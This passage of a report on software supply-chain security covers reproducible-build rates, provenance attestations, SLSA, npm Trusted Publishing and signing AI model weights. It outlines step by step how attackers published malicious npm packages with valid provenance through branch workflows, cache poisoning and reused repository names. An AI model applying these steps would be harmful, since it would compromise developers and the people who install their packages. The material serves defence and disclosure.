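|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68%) | 5,908 (57%) |
| Identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (10%) | 1,131 (11%) |
| Equivalent, according to daleq4py | About 3,590 (34%) | About 4,370 (42%) |

Only about one release in ten could be reproduced exactly, even though the packages were popular and of the easiest kind to reproduce. OSS Rebuild failed on LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it didn't support the program used to package that version, and Macaron failed on a test version of LiteLLM 1.84.0 because a build tool was unavailable.

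So many legitimate releases fail to reproduce that a registry can't treat every mismatch as an attack. A mismatch is stronger evidence of one when all of the package's earlier releases matched.

Google runs OSS Rebuild as a public service. According to Google's description, quoted in Willison (2025), the system works out how a package was probably built, rebuilds it, then normalizes the rebuilt and published files and compares them. If they match, Google publishes the build instructions and a signed record of the result. Where automation fails, Google accepts instructions written by hand, and it has experimented with using language models to work out the steps from a project's documentation. According to its project page, OSS Rebuild covers only the most popular packages on npm, PyPI and crates.io.

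Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own tool on 600 packages. OSS Rebuild verified 158 (26%) and theirs verified 331 (55%). Even among packages that OSS Rebuild already tracked, it verified 26% of those from PyPI and 46% of those from npm. The researchers ran OSS Rebuild themselves and may have missed settings that Google uses, so Google's own service could verify more.

Reproducibility rates can be much higher when one organization controls the builds. Nix is a package manager that records the exact source and tools for everything it builds. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found that 98.28% of Nix's Python packages were reproducible in April 2023, up from a low of 27.64% in December 2017. However, most Python developers install wheels from PyPI rather than Nix's builds.

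### AI packages with compiled code

Nobody seems to have published a reproducibility rate for AI packages as a group or for packages with CUDA code, which runs on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 of their 12,180 releases because they contained compiled code, which neither tool can rebuild. Solarin and colleagues included compiled packages, which matched far less often than pure Python ones, but did not report CUDA packages separately.

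CUDA packages are probably among the hardest to reproduce. They contain machine code for particular generations of GPU, so a rebuild needs the same CUDA version, compilers, settings and list of target GPUs. PyTorch and vLLM both include such code, so the software that loads and runs models is among the least likely to benefit from independent rebuilding today.

### Provenance, SLSA and Trusted Publishing

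A provenance attestation doesn't require anyone to repeat the build. For the shop's gateway, it might contain this information:

```
file:        gateway-2.4-py3-none-any.whl
hash:        (the wheel's SHA-256 hash)
repository:  github.com/gateway-project/gateway
commit:      (the commit that started the build)
workflow:    release.yml
built by:    GitHub Actions
signature:   (from the build service)
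```

The shop can check that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the wheel and that the repository is the one it expects. But it still has to trust the build service, because a compromised build can produce a harmful wheel with a valid attestation.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how far an attestation can be trusted. At build level 1, provenance exists but may be easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing keys away from the project's build commands. No level requires a reproducible build or shows that the source is safe.

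Trusted Publishing controls who may upload a package. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow (a file of automated build steps) to accept, and the build service then proves its identity with a short-lived token. npm has offered this since July 2025. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, announced that packages published this way would get provenance attestations by default, though npm's documentation lists exceptions, such as packages built from private repositories or with CircleCI.

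| Technique | What it can prove | Who the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | This source and these tools produce this file | The authors of the source and tools, and at least one independent builder |
| Provenance attestation | A particular build service made this file, starting from this repository and commit | The build service and everyone who can change the workflow |
| SLSA build level | How well the build service protects its attestations | The service, and whoever assessed it |
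| Trusted Publishing | The upload came from an approved repository and workflow | The registry, the build service and everyone who can run the workflow |

An attestation can also help someone rebuild a package, but only a little. Solarin and colleagues found that rebuilds matched the published package much more often when it had an attestation. But when they rebuilt the same packages without using the attestations, the success rate changed by at most 3.6 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from the better habits of projects that publish attestations.

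Sometimes the attested commit isn't the right one. Dietrich and White found that the attestation for `freezegun` 1.5.2 recorded the commit that started the release process, which then made another commit to update the version number. Macaron followed the attestation, so it built version 1.5.1.

Solarin and colleagues found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. The shop therefore couldn't reject every package without one, but it could investigate if a package that normally has an attestation appeared without it.

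### Which attacks each technique can detect

| Where the attacker gets in | Independent rebuild | Provenance attestation | Trusted Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | No, because the rebuild includes the harmful change | No, but it records which commit to investigate | No |
| Build server | Yes, if the second builder uses clean tools | Usually not, because the signature is valid | No |
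| Publishing credential | Yes, because the file doesn't match the source | Yes, if users require an attestation from the expected repository | Prevents theft of long-lived tokens if the maintainer stops using them |
| Registry | Yes, if the registry replaces the file | Yes, because the hash no longer matches | No |

In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers uploaded their versions with a stolen token. A user who required an attestation from LiteLLM's repository could have rejected those versions. A successful rebuild from the public source would also have exposed the extra code, as it would have in the `agent-framework` attack.

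The October attack on LiteLLM came through the company's own release pipeline, so an attestation from that pipeline would have been valid. A rebuild could have exposed the malware only if the attacker had added it during the build rather than to the source code.

None of these checks detects accidental flaws. A rebuild of the vulnerable `langchain-core` would include the same failure to escape the reserved key, and accurate provenance would not reveal it. Pinning every build tool to get identical files can even preserve a flaw, as with the old build containers that keep putting unpatched libraries into new wheels.

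### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Several npm attacks in 2026 show that a valid attestation proves little if nobody checks its details. On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a program that steals credentials. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm identified the trusted workflow by its file name and did not check which of the repository's branches (separate lines of changes) it was on. The attackers created temporary branches, each with a fake workflow of that name. The packages' provenance correctly recorded these branches.

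A user could have blocked these releases by accepting only builds from the project's main branch. npm has deleted the malicious versions, but Boost Security Labs, which published Proulx's article, could still find the branch and commit behind one of them from its attestation in a permanent public log of signatures.

Attackers used a more complicated method in May against TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

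1. The attackers proposed a change to the project, and an automated workflow ran their code with too much access.
2. Their code put harmful files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow ran, the harmful files copied its short-lived publishing token from memory and published directly to npm.

Trusted Publishing had replaced the long-lived token with a short-lived one, but the attackers needed a token only for a moment. In June, GitHub made the shared cache read-only for less trusted workflows, which blocks the route used in step 2.

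Valid provenance appeared on malicious packages again in August and September. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that Trusted Publishing confirms who published a release but not whether that person meant to publish it.

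npm's staged publishing addresses this. The build system can only submit a release, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second form of identification before users can install it. This would stop an attacker who controls only the workflow, provided the maintainer notices that something is wrong.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

Trusted Publishing can also fail if the registry identifies the publisher incorrectly. In October 2026, the company Bloom Security disclosed that npm had been identifying some repositories by name alone. A name can change hands, as Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*:

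1. A maintainer tells npm to trust the repository `owner/project`.
2. The maintainer later renames, moves or deletes the repository, which frees the name.
3. An attacker registers the name and adds a workflow with the expected file name.
4. npm accepts the attacker's workflow and lets it publish a new version of the maintainer's package.

The attacker didn't need to steal a password or token. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and included it in its tokens, but npm didn't check it. The attack worked only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package, because npm recorded the number at the first successful release (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

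Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package. The release had a valid attestation for the attacker's repository, which had the same name as the maintainer's old one. A user who checked only the name could easily have accepted the release. Even an independent rebuild would have matched it if the builder had followed the attestation to the attacker's source.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. According to npm's documentation, a new configuration now expires unless it is used to publish successfully within two days, and the first release ties it to the repository's "immutable identity". GitHub told Zorz that this limits the risk when a repository name changes owner. It did not say whether it had also tied older configurations to their repositories.

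The count of more than 1,500 exposed packages comes from Bloom, and npm's documentation doesn't confirm it. Bloom accounted for GitHub's block on reusing some popular repository names. It did not establish whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

Most of the exposed packages were obscure. Together they had a little over a million downloads a month, about as many as LiteLLM gets in ten hours. Bloom argues that coding agents increase the danger because they install so many packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's finding that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against such risks, and these figures cover its own sample of companies. Bloom did catch a customer's agent trying to install one of the exposed packages, though exposed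 packages aren't necessarily malicious.

### Model weights and signatures

A model's weights are much harder to rebuild than a package. An outsider would need the same training data, code and settings, which few developers of large models publish in full, and enough computing power to repeat the training. A second training run could cost as much as the first.

Even the original developer would rarely get exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits:

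```
(1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010
```

A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs, which can slightly change the rounded result. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so these tiny differences can grow. Developers can force some calculations into a fixed order, but this is slower, and a different GPU or software version may still change the result.

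Normalization lets a tool safely ignore differences between builds such as timestamps, but it can't be relied on for model weights because no general method can tell whether a small difference between two sets of weights is harmless rounding or deliberate tampering.

Some later steps are easier to check. Converting a pickle file to safetensors, for example, should leave every weight unchanged, so anyone with both files can compare the numbers. (It is safest to open the pickle in an isolated environment.)

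A developer can sign a model's weights by computing a hash of each file in the model and signing a list of the hashes. After downloading the model, the shop can check the signature and compare the hashes before loading anything. This detects files that someone replaced on the hosting service or that were damaged during the download.

A signature on a model's files shows that someone with access to the developer's signing key or account approved those exact files. It doesn't show what data the developer used, whether the model has a hidden backdoor, or whether the files are safe to load. A signed pickle file can still run commands when loaded, and an attacker who takes over the signing account can sign a harmful model.

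A signature protects only users who check it, and the results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that few do. Fine-tuning creates new weights that the original signature doesn't cover, so whoever fine-tunes the model has to sign them.
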